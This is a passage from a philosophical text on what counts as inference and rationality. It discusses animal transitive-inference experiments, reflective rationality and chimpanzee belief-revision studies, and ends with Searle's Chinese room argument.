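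Boghossian objects that any transition could be hard-wired. A creature could move automatically from the axioms of arithmetic to Fermat's Last Theorem, and he denies that this would be inference. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum can agree, since they count a transition as inference only if it follows a rule that ignores subject matter. For the same reason, they deny that a system wired to go straight from "it is raining" to "the streets are wet" is inferring. Boghossian's objection about responsibility is harder to answer. We don't blame people for the built-in way their eyes make two equal lines look unequal, and it is unclear why we should blame them for built-in steps between thoughts.

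Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum distinguish bare inferential transitions from a richer kind of inference, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse. They imagine a logician who has come to reject the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Her mind still follows the rule, so she makes the same bare transitions as everyone else, but she wouldn't endorse them by thinking "p, therefore q". This distinction seems sensible, because the bare transitions explain how her thoughts lead to one another, and the endorsement comes closer to what Boghossian wants to hold her responsible for.

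### Lions that hunt giraffes

Requiring sentence-like thoughts may rule out inference in animals and infants, and the taking condition seems even more likely to do so. The philosopher Cameron Buckner proposed a third account partly for this reason. As Gottlieb and colleagues describe his view, inference in its simplest form is a judgment that the present situation resembles others of a certain type. He treats inference as a refined form of association, with no sharp break between the two.

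His example is a group of lions in the Selous Game Reserve. Lions don't usually hunt giraffes, whose kick can be deadly, but these lions have learned that a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed can't kick them, and they attack it there. Although a giraffe looks much the same to a lioness wherever it stands, she treats it as prey in the riverbed and as a danger elsewhere. She can do this by judging that the situation is like earlier ones in which the hunt succeeded, and acting on that judgment, without needing a rule about giraffes and sand.

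The lioness is clearly doing something more sophisticated than the man who thinks of pepper. It is less clear that she is inferring, because she would presumably stop hunting in a particular riverbed only after some bad experiences there, and associations change in the same way. Buckner can accept this, since he thinks inferences are a special kind of association. The Brains Blog's *Inference in (neuro)cognitive systems* (2025) likewise argues for a continuum from merely causal transitions to conscious inferences in language, on which a transition's place depends on the system and the task. The ends of a continuum can still really differ, as day and night do despite dusk. But if only the more refined associations can be rational, the account must specify how refined they have to be. AlexNet, the network that learned to label pandas, also sorts new cases by their similarity to old ones.

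### An infant, a calculator and a bad reasoner

A one-year-old who has watched a ball go around an obstacle expects it to go straight once the obstacle is gone. Accounts of inference differ on whether she infers this. Boghossian is confident that older children infer, as when a boy playing hide-and-seek sees a girl's bicycle leaning against a tree and concludes that she must be hiding somewhere else. He conjectures that children acquire the idea of one thing following from another when they learn to distinguish appearance from reality, at about three or four. By that standard the one-year-old probably doesn't infer. Melis (2026), in *The Study of Inference in Philosophy and Comparative Psychology*, defends an unreflective notion of taking, on which she might. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, the answer depends on whether her thoughts have the right structure and her mind has the right rules,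 and her inability to talk doesn't settle either question. Buckner's account most easily counts her as inferring, provided that she recognises the scene as similar to others in which things moved directly to their goal.

A calculator produces the right answer to 17 × 23 every time. Boghossian denies that it infers, because nobody holds a calculator responsible for its reasoning, though we may blame its designer. On Buckner's account it presumably doesn't infer either, since it applies an exact procedure and doesn't compare the problem with anything it has encountered before. The bare inferential transition account comes closest to counting such a machine as inferring. A logic calculator that prints "q" whenever someone enters "p" and "if p then q" follows a built-in formal rule, and nothing else intervenes. If it still isn't inferring, that must be because its symbols aren't thoughts, so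 the account relies on a prior explanation of what makes something a thought.

The third case is a gambler who sees red come up five times on a fair roulette wheel and concludes that black is due. All three accounts have to allow for bad inferences, because otherwise no one could be criticised for making one. Boghossian's account allows for this one, since the gambler takes the run of reds to support his conclusion. Buckner can compare the gambler to a lioness who attacks a giraffe where the sand is slightly too shallow and gets kicked in the head, because she wrongly judged the situation to be like earlier ones.

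For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, misinference is a performance error, in which another mental system or something at a lower level, such as brain damage, disrupts a rule. But the gambler may be neither distracted nor injured. They could say instead that he believes black is due after five reds and applies a good rule to this false belief. His mistake would then be in a premise, not in his reasoning. This is plausible for a gambler who would state the belief if asked, but less plausible for one who makes the same bet and rejects the belief when he hears it. They might have to say that he only associated a run of reds with black, and so did not reason at all.

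### Choosing B over D

Psychologists have tried to distinguish inference from association in animals by testing whether the animals can put things in order. Someone who knows that Ann is taller than Bea, and that Bea is taller than Cat, can work out that Ann is taller than Cat without seeing the two together. Animals that live in groups could use this ability to avoid fights. Allen's *Transitive inference in animals* reviews the attempts to find it.

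In the simplest experiment, an animal learns to choose A over B and B over C, where the letters stand for arbitrary shapes or smells. The experimenter then offers it A and C together for the first time. Rats and pigeons usually choose A, but this is weak evidence of inference, since A has always brought a reward and C never has.

The standard experiment uses five items. The animal learns to choose A over B, B over C, C over D, and D over E, and then faces the untrained pair B and D. Choosing B had earned a reward when it appeared with C but not with A, and choosing D had earned one when it appeared with E but not with C. Each was the right choice half the time, so the animal can't choose between them by their records alone. Rats, pigeons and monkeys reliably choose B, and some researchers took this as unambiguous evidence of inference.

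However, B had kept better company. According to the theory of value transfer, which Lorenzo von Fersen and colleagues put forward in 1991, an unrewarded item gains some value from the rewarded item beside it. B appeared with A, which always won, and D appeared with C, which won only half the time. To see how this works, let an item's own value be the share of its training pairs in which it was the right choice, and suppose that it also gains a fifth of the value of the item that beat it. The fraction is invented, but any positive fraction below a half also puts B ahead of D. A has a value of 1, and then

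B = 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.7

C = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.64

D = 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.628.

An animal that simply picks the item with the higher value will choose B over D, although it has no idea that the items form a series.

Thomas Zentall and Lou Sherburne tested value transfer in 1994 by training pigeons on two pairs. Choosing A over B always brought a reward, and choosing C over D brought one half the time. Choosing B or D never did. Nothing connected the two pairs, so there was no order to infer, but the pigeons still tended to choose B over D. The experiment shows that value transfer occurs in pigeons, but not that it fully explains choices between items in a series. In 2001 Carlo De Lillo and colleagues showed that a simple artificial neural network that learns only by correcting its errors also chooses B over D when the items form a series. Like animals and children, it did better on pairs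 that included an item from either end.

Researchers have looked for versions of the task that such mechanisms would fail. Brendan McGonigle and Margaret Chalmers trained monkeys on groups of three, such as two As and a B, and then offered them B, C and D together. The monkeys generally chose B, though less reliably than when they saw only B and D. De Lillo's team knew of no network that could handle both the pairs and the triples. This is weak evidence that the monkeys were doing more than the network, because a better network might handle both without representing the order.

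A longer series is a better test. With seven items, from A to G, the experimenter can offer C and E, whose immediate neighbours have equally good records. If only the value that an item earns directly can transfer, C and E have equal value, and an animal that relied on it should choose at random. A defender of association can say that transferred value also transfers. With the invented numbers above, E would then have a value of 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.628 = 0.6256, against 0.64 for C. The gap is a fifth of the one between B and D, and it keeps shrinking as the series gets longer. Allen notes that this reply can be repeated until it becomes implausible, but people will disagree about when that is. The training is also laborious. The five pinyon jays and five scrub jays that Alan Bond and colleagues successfully trained in 2003 needed hundreds of exposures to the pairs.

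Animals seem to learn real hierarchies much faster. A troop of 80 baboons contains 3,160 possible pairs, and monkeys quickly adjust when two animals swap ranks. In an experiment by Jacques Beaugrand and colleagues (1997), hens watched a single encounter between a hen that dominated them and a stranger. If the stranger won, they never attacked it, and gave in at once if it attacked them. This fits a transitive inference, since the stranger beat a hen that could beat them. If the stranger lost, they were more likely to attack it and win than if they knew nothing about it. That doesn't follow by transitivity, because either of two hens that lose to the same rival could outrank the other. Perhaps the hens were also wary of winners and bold towards losers.

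Allen suspects that laboratory animals learn slowly because they have no indication that the shapes or smells form a series. After rewarding A over B, B over C and C over D, the experimenter could still reward D over A. An animal that chooses B over D is therefore making a reasonable guess about an order the experimenter happened to impose, not deducing it from what it has seen.

The most direct evidence for two processes comes from a study of brain damage in rats. Jeffery Dusek and Howard Eichenbaum (1997) damaged the hippocampus, a region important for memory, in some of the rats. These rats could still learn the separate pairs of smells, but were worse than healthy rats at choosing B over D. If value transfer were enough to produce this choice, rats that had learned the pairs should have made it as well as healthy rats did, unless the damage also disrupted the transfer. Dusek and Eichenbaum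 suggest that the hippocampus helps represent the order of the smells.

Allen concludes that the answer to whether animals reason or associate in these tasks is perhaps "Both". He doubts that the difference has a useful general definition, but thinks it is clear enough in this case. An engineer would use one design for a machine that stores the whole series and looks up the relative position of any two items, and a different design for a machine that only links each item to a response of a certain strength.

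A rat that stores the series might still not infer in the other senses. Boghossian doubts that animals control their thinking in the way he requires, since it is hard to see how they could have chosen to do otherwise. For Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum, it depends on how the rat stores the order. If it has separate sentence-like thoughts that B comes before C and C before D, and a formal rule combines them, it makes an inference. If it has something more like a picture of five smells in a row, it can see that B is ahead of D without inferring it.

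## Weighing one's own reasons

A rat that has learned the order of five smells, A to E, may be able to work out that B comes before D, but it probably can't ask whether its training was a reliable guide to that order. A person could ask this, and she would trust the training less if she learned that the experimenter had mixed up the bottles. Many philosophers think an agent is rational only if it can treat its reasons as reasons and assess how good they are. This requirement resembles Boghossian's taking condition, but it concerns what an agent can do with its reasons in general rather than what happens in a single inference.

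### Stepping back from a belief

The American philosopher Christine Korsgaard has given one of the best-known versions of this view. A deer that sees a wolf believes a wolf is nearby and runs. People are also inclined to believe what they seem to see and to do what they want, but they can ask whether the inclination gives them a reason to believe or act. Korsgaard allows that animals are intelligent, since they learn from experience and solve problems. She reserves the word "reason" for the ability to examine the grounds of one's own beliefs and actions, and she thinks this ability also makes people responsible for them.

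In *Are Humans the Only Rational Animals?*, Melis and Monsó (2023) take two requirements from her work. The agent must identify its evidence as evidence and assess it in thought. Their example is Bill, who believes that the next railway strike will not go ahead. When asked why, he says he heard on BBC radio that the workers' demands have been accepted. His answer shows that he can tell relevant facts from irrelevant ones, such as the weather forecast, and that he understands why accepting the demands makes a strike less likely.

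Because people usually show both abilities by answering the question "why?", many philosophers have concluded that reflection requires language.

### Davidson on surprise and language

Davidson went further and argued that a creature without language has no beliefs at all, and so has no reasons to assess. He discussed an example from the philosopher Norman Malcolm, in which a dog chases a cat towards an oak. The cat swerves and climbs a maple, but the dog doesn't notice and paws at the trunk of the oak. Malcolm thought the dog plainly believes that the cat went up the oak. Davidson asked exactly what the dog believes. If the oak is also the oldest tree in sight, does the dog believe that the cat went up the oldest tree in sight? We could ask a person this question, but nothing the dog does seems to settle it.

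This shows at most that a dog's beliefs are less definite than ours. Davidson's main argument is more ambitious:

1. A creature that has desires, intentions or any other attitudes also has beliefs.
2. A creature that has beliefs has the concept of belief.
3. A creature that has the concept of belief has a language.
4. Animals other than humans have no language.
5. So they have no beliefs, desires or intentions.

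The first premise is plausible, since the dog could hardly want to catch the cat without having some belief about where the cat is. Davidson supported the second with an example about surprise. You believe there is a coin in your pocket, but you empty the pocket and find nothing. He thought that to be surprised, you must notice that your belief was false, so you must have the idea of a belief that can be false. He also thought that nothing could have beliefs without being open to surprise.

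Davidson supported the third premise by appealing to communication. When two speakers disagree about which tree the cat is in, each can learn that what someone believes may differ from what is true. He admitted that he could not prove communication was the only way to learn this.

In *Davidson on Believers*, Roskies grants the fourth premise but objects that the argument works only if "concept of belief" changes meaning partway through. In a strong sense, having the concept means being able to attribute false beliefs to others. Most three-year-olds fail the standard tests of this ability, yet they obviously have many beliefs, so the second premise looks false. In a weak sense, having the concept means only grasping that the world may not be as one takes it to be. The second premise is then easier to accept, but we have little reason to think that only speakers have the concept.

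The example of surprise is also less convincing than it first seems. A dog that finds its bowl empty looks surprised, and so did the infants who saw a ball take a needless detour. Davidson would have to say that they had mistaken expectations but did not realise they had them. It would then be unclear why such expectations are not beliefs.

Roskies also finds a tension with Davidson's own method of attributing whatever beliefs make best sense of a creature's behaviour. Davidson would not deny beliefs to a person who never spoke, and the dog's behaviour makes good sense if it thinks the cat is in the oak. Speech may be the best evidence of belief without being the only evidence. Similarly, a rash is good evidence of Lyme disease, although some patients never get one and many rashes have other causes.

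### Honeybees that could break a rule

In *Rationality* (1964), Jonathan Bennett started with behaviour that is clearly not rational and asked what he would have to add to make it rational. Dennett retraces Bennett's steps in *Jonathan Bennett's Rationality*.

A honeybee that has found food returns to the hive and performs a "waggle dance", from which other bees learn where the food is. The dances are so regular that a biologist can write down the rules connecting dance and location. Bennett says that these rules cover the dancing, but not that the bees have rules by which they dance. To have a rule, a creature must be able to break it. Other bees should also respond in some recognisable way when, and only when, they know that a dance has broken the rule.

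Bennett therefore imagines bees that perform a special dance of denial when they catch a mistake. He then gives them dances about the past and the future, about danger as well as food, and dances whose parts they can recombine. Even this isn't enough, because one bee could discredit every claim by denying everything. The bees also need a way to object that another bee has given a bad reason, which requires them to grasp general truths about what supports what. Bees that could do all this would be criticising one another's evidence, which real honeybees never do.

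Bennett's standard is demanding, but he insisted that it concerns behaviour and not hidden causes. So requiring an agent to weigh reasons doesn't settle whether rationality depends on inner processes. Block's lookup-table machine could store a fitting criticism of every bad argument anyone might type during its hour-long conversation, and people who think the machine isn't rational would presumably not change their minds.

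Dennett objects that Bennett leaves out the cases in between. Some gazelles leap high into the air while a predator chases them. This advertises their strength, so the predator does better to pursue a weaker animal. Natural selection favoured leaping for this reason, but the gazelle need not have any idea what the reason is. Dennett would say that it does something for a reason without having a reason for doing it. He adds that young children say thousands of things before they show clear signs of having reasons for what they say, and Bennett's standard would imply that they aren't yet communicating.

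### A new layer or a different kind of mind

The philosopher Matthew Boyle argues in "Additive Theories of Rationality" (2016) that reason transforms the whole of an animal's mind, including its perception and desire. He rejects the natural view, which he calls an additive theory, that people have the same kinds of perceptions and desires as other animals, plus an ability to inspect them. On Boyle's theory, acquiring reason is like learning to read. Someone who can read sees words on the page from the start, rather than seeing meaningless shapes and then interpreting them.

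Boyle argues that additive theories face two problems like those Descartes faced when he divided the mind from the body. If a person's perception is the same as it would be in an animal without reason, it may push her towards a belief, but it is hard to see how it could give her a reason for that belief. It is also hard to see why the subject that feels the push is also the one that judges it. Boyle avoids both problems by denying that a person's perception is separate from her reason in this way. Seeing dark clouds already gives the woman with the umbrella something she could cite as a reason, even if she never considers it.

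An additive theorist could reply to the first problem that a perception needs no special ingredient to be a reason, since dark clouds make rain more likely whoever is looking at them. Boyle's view also makes childhood puzzling. Blakey, Rafetseder and colleagues (2025), in *Nonverbal Rationality?*, point out that if rationality requires an ability to answer "why do you believe that?", it begins between the ages of five and seven. A two-year-old would then have a different kind of mind from the one she will have at seven, and we would need to explain how one becomes the other. Boyle could answer that a gradual change can still produce something of a different kind, as when a tadpole becomes a frog. That is true, but this answer makes his claim hard to test, because evidence that children and apes share many abilities with adults wouldn't count against it.

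### Toddlers, drivers and a regress

If rationality requires actual reflection, much of what adults do doesn't qualify, and neither does what infants do. A driver who brakes because a child has run into the road doesn't first consider whether seeing the child is good evidence that it is there. Defenders of the criterion reply that she only needs to be able to reflect, and that she could explain herself afterwards. This reply counts the driver as rational but still excludes toddlers. A two-year-old who expects to find apples in the cupboard, looks inside and finds none will stop believing that they are there. She has changed her mind in response to evidence, so it seems wrong to put her in the same category as a stone, which can't do that.

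Another objection is that judging a reason to be good would itself require a reason. Suppose Bill's belief about the strike is rational only if he has judged that the radio report is good evidence. If he made that judgment carelessly, it could hardly make his belief rational. So he needs a reason for the judgment too, perhaps the BBC's past accuracy, and he must then judge that reason to be good, and so on. Either he never finishes, or at some point he makes a rational judgment without assessing his reasons for it. But if that judgment can be rational, the original belief might have been rational without such an assessment too. Melis and Blakey (2025), in *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively*, cite regress arguments of this kind by Boghossian, Kornblith and Wright to defend unreflective rationality.

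The defender can again say that Bill only needs to be able to assess any reason that someone challenges, so he doesn't have to complete an endless series of judgments. But if he never assessed the report, then no assessment made his belief rational when he formed it. Presumably the way he responded to what he heard made it rational, and a creature that can't reflect might respond to evidence in the same way. The regress therefore supports the view that rational belief doesn't require reflection, which is a further achievement of some rational agents.

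### The gazelle and the broken thermometer

Melis and Monsó accept this view and divide responsiveness to evidence into two kinds. An agent is unreflectively responsive if it forms and revises beliefs as its evidence changes. It is reflectively responsive if it can also identify something as evidence and assess it.

They illustrate the first kind with a thirsty gazelle at a waterhole. She looks around, detects no predators and believes it is safe to drink. Then she hears a rustle in the bushes, believes it is not safe, and runs. The rustle is an overriding defeater, evidence that replaces a belief with its opposite. To respond to it, the gazelle needs thoughts about predators and bushes, but not about whether her evidence is good.

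An undermining defeater, by contrast, suggests that a piece of evidence is unreliable without supporting the opposite belief. Suppose a thermometer shows that your son has a fever, and you then discover that the thermometer is broken. You lose your reason for thinking he is ill without gaining one for thinking he is well. Melis and Monsó argue that to respond properly, you have to single out the reading as evidence and judge that it may be misleading. Those are the two abilities they took from Korsgaard, so an animal that responded to undermining defeaters would be reflecting.

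They also argue that weighing one's own reasons needn't involve language. Many researchers doubt that animals without language can think about their own thoughts, but an agent can judge evidence to be unreliable without doing that. Someone who decides that a thermometer is broken is thinking about the thermometer, and a monkey that judged another monkey's calls to be misleading would be thinking about the calls.

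The philosopher Frank Hofmann rejects an argument that uses the same point to deny that animals respond to reasons at all. According to the argument, anyone who responds to reasons must be able to respond to undermining defeaters, and this requires the concepts of belief and of a reason, so a creature without those concepts never responds to reasons. The first step is doubtful because the gazelle responds sensibly to the rustle whether or not she could ever learn to distrust her ears.

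An animal may stop following a bad informant without having judged the informant unreliable. If a man keeps pointing a dog towards empty bowls, the dog may simply tire of following him, thinking only "no food here" each time. Melis and Monsó therefore propose a stricter test than whether the animal stops following. The animal should refuse to follow the unreliable informant the first time they meet in a new context, but follow a reliable informant there without hesitation. If the man now taps on a box in another room, the dog has a reason to ignore the tap if it has judged him unreliable, but not if it has only grown tired of his pointing.

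### Monkeys, dogs and grapes behind lenses

Several older experiments come close to this test, although their designers had other aims. In 1988 Dorothy Cheney and Robert Seyfarth hid loudspeakers near wild vervet monkeys and repeatedly played one monkey's "wrr" call, which normally signals that another group is near. No group appeared, so the listeners stopped paying much attention to that monkey's wrrs, though they still attended to everyone else's. They also paid less attention to the same monkey's "chutter", a different call for aggressive encounters with other groups, and were quick to dismiss it, although Melis and Monsó acknowledge that they didn't ignore it altogether from the start.

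Akiko Takaoka and colleagues (2015) tested dogs with a person who pointed to food correctly, then misleadingly, and then correctly again. In the last phase, the dogs tended not to follow her pointing. When a different person pointed in that phase, the dogs did follow, so they had not just lost interest in the task.

In an experiment by Carla Krachun and colleagues (2016), chimpanzees chose between a large grape that looked small through one lens and a small grape that looked large through another. All of them learned to choose the grape that was really larger. Melis and Monsó take this to suggest that the chimpanzees had a thought such as "the grape only seems small". A chimpanzee with that thought would be treating the grape's appearance as misleading evidence.

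In *Animal rationality through higher-order reasons*, Niederl and Virányi (2026) are sympathetic to the general approach but think simple associations can explain the results of both the dog and the grape experiments. The dogs learned that the person was unreliable by repeatedly finding an empty container where she had pointed. Each empty container was an overriding defeater, and a series of them would weaken any association between her pointing and food. Since the same person made the same gesture in the test, the dogs' hesitation may show only that this association was weaker. The chimpanzees could likewise have learned to avoid whichever grape looked larger inside a box, because choosing it repeatedly got them the smaller one.

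Niederl and Virányi call this the Acquisition Problem. If an animal can learn that a source is unreliable only through its own disappointments, those disappointments will usually explain its later behaviour too. This objection is strong against the conclusion about dogs but weaker for the grapes, because chimpanzees usually need hundreds of trials to learn to choose the smaller of two rewards in order to get the larger, and Sheba never managed it when the sweets were in front of her.

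Blakey and colleagues designed an experiment to meet the stricter standard. In it, 36 two-year-olds, 39 dogs and 21 pigs watched two people indicate which of two screens hid a reward. One person was always right and the other only half the time. Each person crouched by a screen in the first set of trials, lifted something in the second and made a sound in the third. If the subjects had concluded that one person was unreliable, they should have distrusted her as soon as she switched to a new action.

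None of the three species treated the two people differently, even on the first trial with a new action. In later tasks that involved choosing between the two, the subjects chose the reliable one 49.78% of the time, no better than chance. The subjects followed both people less as the experiment went on. Blakey and colleagues suggest that they may have come to distrust the pair as a single source, or may just have become less certain what to do.

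The null result doesn't prove that these animals and children can't reflect, because the task may have been too subtle. ARED, a research project at the University of Stirling, reports that adults' success in working out who is reliable also depends on how strong the evidence against an informant is. But two-year-olds also did badly in a study by Blakey, Recelj and colleagues. Three- to six-year-olds revised their beliefs in response to undermining evidence much as adults did, though less strongly, whereas two-year-olds showed the opposite pattern.

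### Five experiments with hidden food

The best evidence for reflection in animals comes from *Chimpanzees rationally revise their beliefs* (Schleihauf, Sanford and colleagues, 2025). The researchers ran five experiments at a sanctuary on Ngamba Island in Uganda, with 15 to 23 chimpanzees in each. A chimpanzee got a clue about which box held food and chose a box, then got another clue and could choose again.

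In the first experiment, the weak clue was a rattle when the experimenter shook one box, and the strong clue was a view of food through a glass pane in the other. In the second, the rattle was the strong clue, and the weak clue was a trace of food beside a box. Projeto GAP's *Chimpanzees change their minds based on evidence, demonstrating, like us, rational thinking* (2025) describes a further precaution: on some trials the chimpanzees got only one clue and one choice, and received whatever was in the box they picked. Because they could not predict whether their first choice would count, they had reason to take it seriously every time.

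The researchers compared the choices with a formal model of rational belief revision. It is Bayesian, which means that each clue multiplies the odds according to its strength:

new odds = old odds × strength of the clue.

Suppose the food is equally likely to be in the left or the right box, so the odds are 1 to 1. Let a weak clue multiply the odds of the box it favours by 2, and a strong clue by 9 (both numbers are invented). If a weak clue favours the left box, the odds become 2 to 1 for the left. A strong clue for the right box then makes them 2 to 9, so a rational chimpanzee should switch. If the strong clue comes first and favours the left box, the odds are 9 to 1, and a weak clue for the right box reduces them only to 9 to 2, so the chimpanzee should stay.

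A chimpanzee that always followed the latest clue would switch in both cases, and one that always stuck to its first choice would switch in neither. *Rational Belief Revision in Chimpanzees*, a 2026 conference abstract on this research, reports that the 15 chimpanzees in these two experiments switched significantly more often when the weak clue came first, as the model predicts (χ² = 14.03 and 20.52, both p < .001).

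Those results also fit a simpler rule of going to the box with the most striking clue and forgetting the rest. The third experiment made this explanation less likely. The chimpanzees had strong evidence for one box, weak evidence for a second and none for a third. When the experimenter took away the first box, they mostly chose the second, so they had kept track of the weaker clue before they needed it.

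The fourth experiment tested whether chimpanzees could tell new evidence from old. In one condition, the experimenter shook the same box twice, so the second rattle added almost no information. In the other, the chimpanzees heard a second piece of food drop into the box. They were significantly more likely to change their minds when the clue was new. An animal that only counted noises would have treated the two conditions alike.

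The fifth experiment introduced undermining defeaters. In the visual version, the chimpanzee chose a box after seeing what looked like food through blurry glass. The experimenter then revealed either a screen with a picture of an apple glued to it or, as a control, a transparent screen. In the sound version, the chimpanzee chose a box that rattled, and the experimenter then revealed either a stone, which could have made the noise, or a leaf, which could not.

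The 22 chimpanzees switched to the other box significantly more often after the picture or the stone than after the transparent screen or the leaf (χ² = 16.27, p < .001). The effect did not differ significantly between sight and sound (p = .743). Jan Engelmann, one of the researchers, told 404 Media that nobody had really believed the animals would do it (*Chimps Are Capable of Human-Like Rational Thought, Breakthrough Study Finds*).

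The chimpanzees made rational choices two or three times as often as non-rational ones, or about 67 to 75% of the time, according to Nautilus' *Chimps Can Change Their Minds. Why Can't We?* (2025). That is well above chance, but it falls short of the claim in Scientific American's *Chimps Can Weigh Evidence and Update Their Beliefs Like Humans Do* that they almost always chose as the model predicted.

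### Thinking about evidence or about stones

Schleihauf and colleagues conclude that the chimpanzees represented and weighed their evidence explicitly, in a reflective process. Niederl and Virányi doubt this because they think the new clues in the study overrode the old ones by making them irrelevant, rather than undermining them by casting doubt on them. A chimpanzee that sees a stone may simply think "that box has a stone in it, not food" and go to the other one, which would be no more reflective than the gazelle's response to the rustle.

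The leaf partly answers this objection. A leaf isn't food either, so if the animals had rejected a box whenever something inedible came out of it, they should have rejected the box with the leaf just as often. They apparently took into account that a stone rattles and a leaf doesn't.

The number of switches doesn't easily settle the question. If nothing else favoured the second box, an animal that had only lost its evidence for the first should have been indifferent between them and switched about half the time, while one that took the stone as proof that the first box held no food should have switched nearly always. Both would switch more often than an animal whose evidence was still good, so we should expect a difference between the stone and the leaf in either case.

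Even if the chimpanzees did respond to the stone as an undermining defeater, they may have done so by thinking about causes and not about evidence. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and there is independently a one in five chance that the first box contains a stone. Either object would make the box rattle, and nothing else would. The chance of a rattle is then 1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6, so after hearing one, the chance that the box contains the apple is

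0.5 / 0.6 ≈ 0.83.

If the experimenter now reveals a stone, the rattle is no longer evidence about the apple, and the chance of an apple falls back to 0.5. If she reveals a leaf, it stays at 0.83. This is how undermining evidence should work, but the calculation is only about apples, stones and noises. A chimpanzee that understood what makes boxes rattle could reach the right answer without thinking of the rattle as evidence.

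Melis and Monsó could reply that disregarding a rattle because a stone explains it is itself a basic way of assessing evidence. Reflection would then be less demanding than Korsgaard's picture of stepping back suggests, and finding it in apes would be unsurprising. But if reflection requires more, the fifth experiment doesn't show that chimpanzees reflect. It does show that they respond to how a clue came about, which the dogs didn't need to do to stop following a bad guide.

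*Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (Jones and Call, 2024) found that chimpanzees were more willing to exchange their chosen cup for a smaller but certain reward when they had not seen where the food went. This suggests that they knew they might be wrong, but a feeling of uncertainty could produce the same behaviour. *Great apes and human children rationally monitor their decisions* (O'Madagain and colleagues, 2022) goes further by testing what apes do when evidence conflicts with a belief they already have. *Metacognition in nonhuman primates* reports that apes and five-year-olds, but not three-year-olds, looked again before their final choice if a second view of the boxes, distorted by lenses, conflicted with the first. *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* mentions Carruthers and Williams's alternative explanation, that apes monitor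 feelings such as uncertainty and effort rather than their own beliefs.

Apes and people may differ more in how they respond to disagreement. In a second experiment by O'Madagain and colleagues, children of both ages tended to check again when a partner chose the other box, while chimpanzees ignored the partner. In the 2026 conference abstract, however, chimpanzees revised their choice more often when they had no evidence and a competitor had strong evidence than when it was the other way round. The effect was only just statistically significant (p = .043), but it suggests that chimpanzees may care about a rival's opinion when they can see that it is well founded. Neither experiment showed participants telling one another that a reason was bad, as Bennett's imaginary bees could.

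Niederl and Virányi suggest a way around the Acquisition Problem. An animal could learn from others that a source is unreliable. If the animal then refused to follow that source at their first meeting, past experience of being misled by the source could not explain the refusal.

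## Intrinsic, derived and as-if mental states

A chimpanzee can discount a rattle only if some of its states are about rattles, boxes or food. A thermometer reading is about a child's temperature, but only because people marked the scale and use it that way. The American philosopher John Searle thinks this difference separates minds from things that only resemble them. If he is right, the same difference helps settle which systems are themselves rational and which only serve the rationality of others.

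### Three kinds of thirst

Compare three sentences:

- "I am thirsty", said by someone who wants a drink.
- "J'ai soif", which is French for "I am thirsty".
- "My lawn is thirsty."

The first sentence reports a real thirst, which has intrinsic intentionality. The speaker wants water whether or not anyone says she does. The French sentence has derived intentionality, because its sounds and marks mean something only through the people who use them. The same is true of the English words in the first sentence, though not of the thirst they report. The third sentence ascribes only as-if intentionality. The lawn needs water and looks dry, but it doesn't want anything. Searle (1997), in *The Explanation of Cognition*, stresses that derived intentionality is real, whereas as-if intentionality is not intentionality at all.

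Searle bases the distinction on whether a feature depends on observers. A banknote has a certain mass whatever anyone thinks, but it is money only because people treat it as money. The fact that they treat it as money doesn't depend on a further observer. Similarly, he thinks derived meaning must lead back to someone whose states have meaning of their own.

This suggests a criterion of rationality. One belief supports another because of what the two are about, so if a system's states are about something only for its users, they support one another only for its users, and the rationality belongs to the users. A customer who adds up a restaurant bill in her head does the calculation herself, but if she uses a pocket calculator, Searle says, only electrical changes occur in the device until someone interprets them as arithmetic. If the calculator displays a total of £900 for two coffees, it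 is faulty but not irrational, though the customer may be irrational if she pays it. The café awning is also arational by this criterion, because its humidity reading is about rain only for the people who built and use it.

### The Chinese room

In the 1970s, Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale wrote programs that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, gets one that is burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. When asked whether he ate it, such a program could answer no, although the story doesn't say so. Some researchers concluded that these programs literally understood the stories.

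Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, imagines running the program himself. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside pass in Chinese stories and questions, and he follows an English rule book to choose which symbols to pass back, recognising them only by their shapes. The rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He also answers questions about English stories, and the people outside find both sets of answers equally good, although he understands only the English ones.

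Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain's Mind a Computer Program?*, puts the argument in steps:

1. Computer programs are formal, which means that they manipulate symbols by shape and not by meaning.
2. Minds have contents, because thoughts are about things.
3. Manipulating symbols by shape is not enough, by itself, to give them content.
4. So running a program is not enough, by itself, to produce a mind.

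The first premise defines what a program is, and few people deny the second. Searle uses the room to support the third, since he has everything the program could give him and still doesn't know what the symbols mean. He adds that he could decide to read them as chess moves while someone looking through the window read them as stock-market predictions. Nothing in the symbols themselves would make one reading correct.

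Searle's argument is broader than Block's. Block's machine lacked intelligence because it looked up whole conversations, so his objection might not apply to a program that worked out its replies. Searle's argument applies to every program, including one that simulates each neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. He still accepts that some machines think, since he regards people as biological machines, and he leaves open whether something made of silicon could. He claims only that a machine wouldn't think just because it ran the right program.

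Many critics give the systems reply, which holds that the man in the room is only one part of a system that includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. They add that no single neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese either. Searle responds that he could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The entire system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese.

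In this response, Searle assumes that nothing inside a person could understand Chinese unless the person did. Suppose someone asks him in Chinese what his favourite colour is, and the rules produce the Chinese for "blue, but I also like green". Searle might prefer red. If the answer expresses anyone's preference, it isn't his, so his ignorance of Chinese doesn't show that nobody is there to understand it. Searle finds the idea of a second mind absurd. He says the part of him that speaks English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. He also objects that the only evidence for a second mind is the good answers, when their value as evidence is what is in dispute. That objection is fair, and his critics haven't shown that the system understands. But to support the third premise, Searle needs a case in which nothing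 understands, and he hasn't shown that the room is one.

The robot reply adds contact with the world by putting the computer inside a robot with a camera and arms, so that it can find hamburgers and pick them up as well as answer questions about them. Searle points out that anyone who gives this reply concedes that manipulating symbols is not enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot, where some of the symbols he receives come from the camera and some of those he hands out move the arms. He doesn't know this and still understands nothing.

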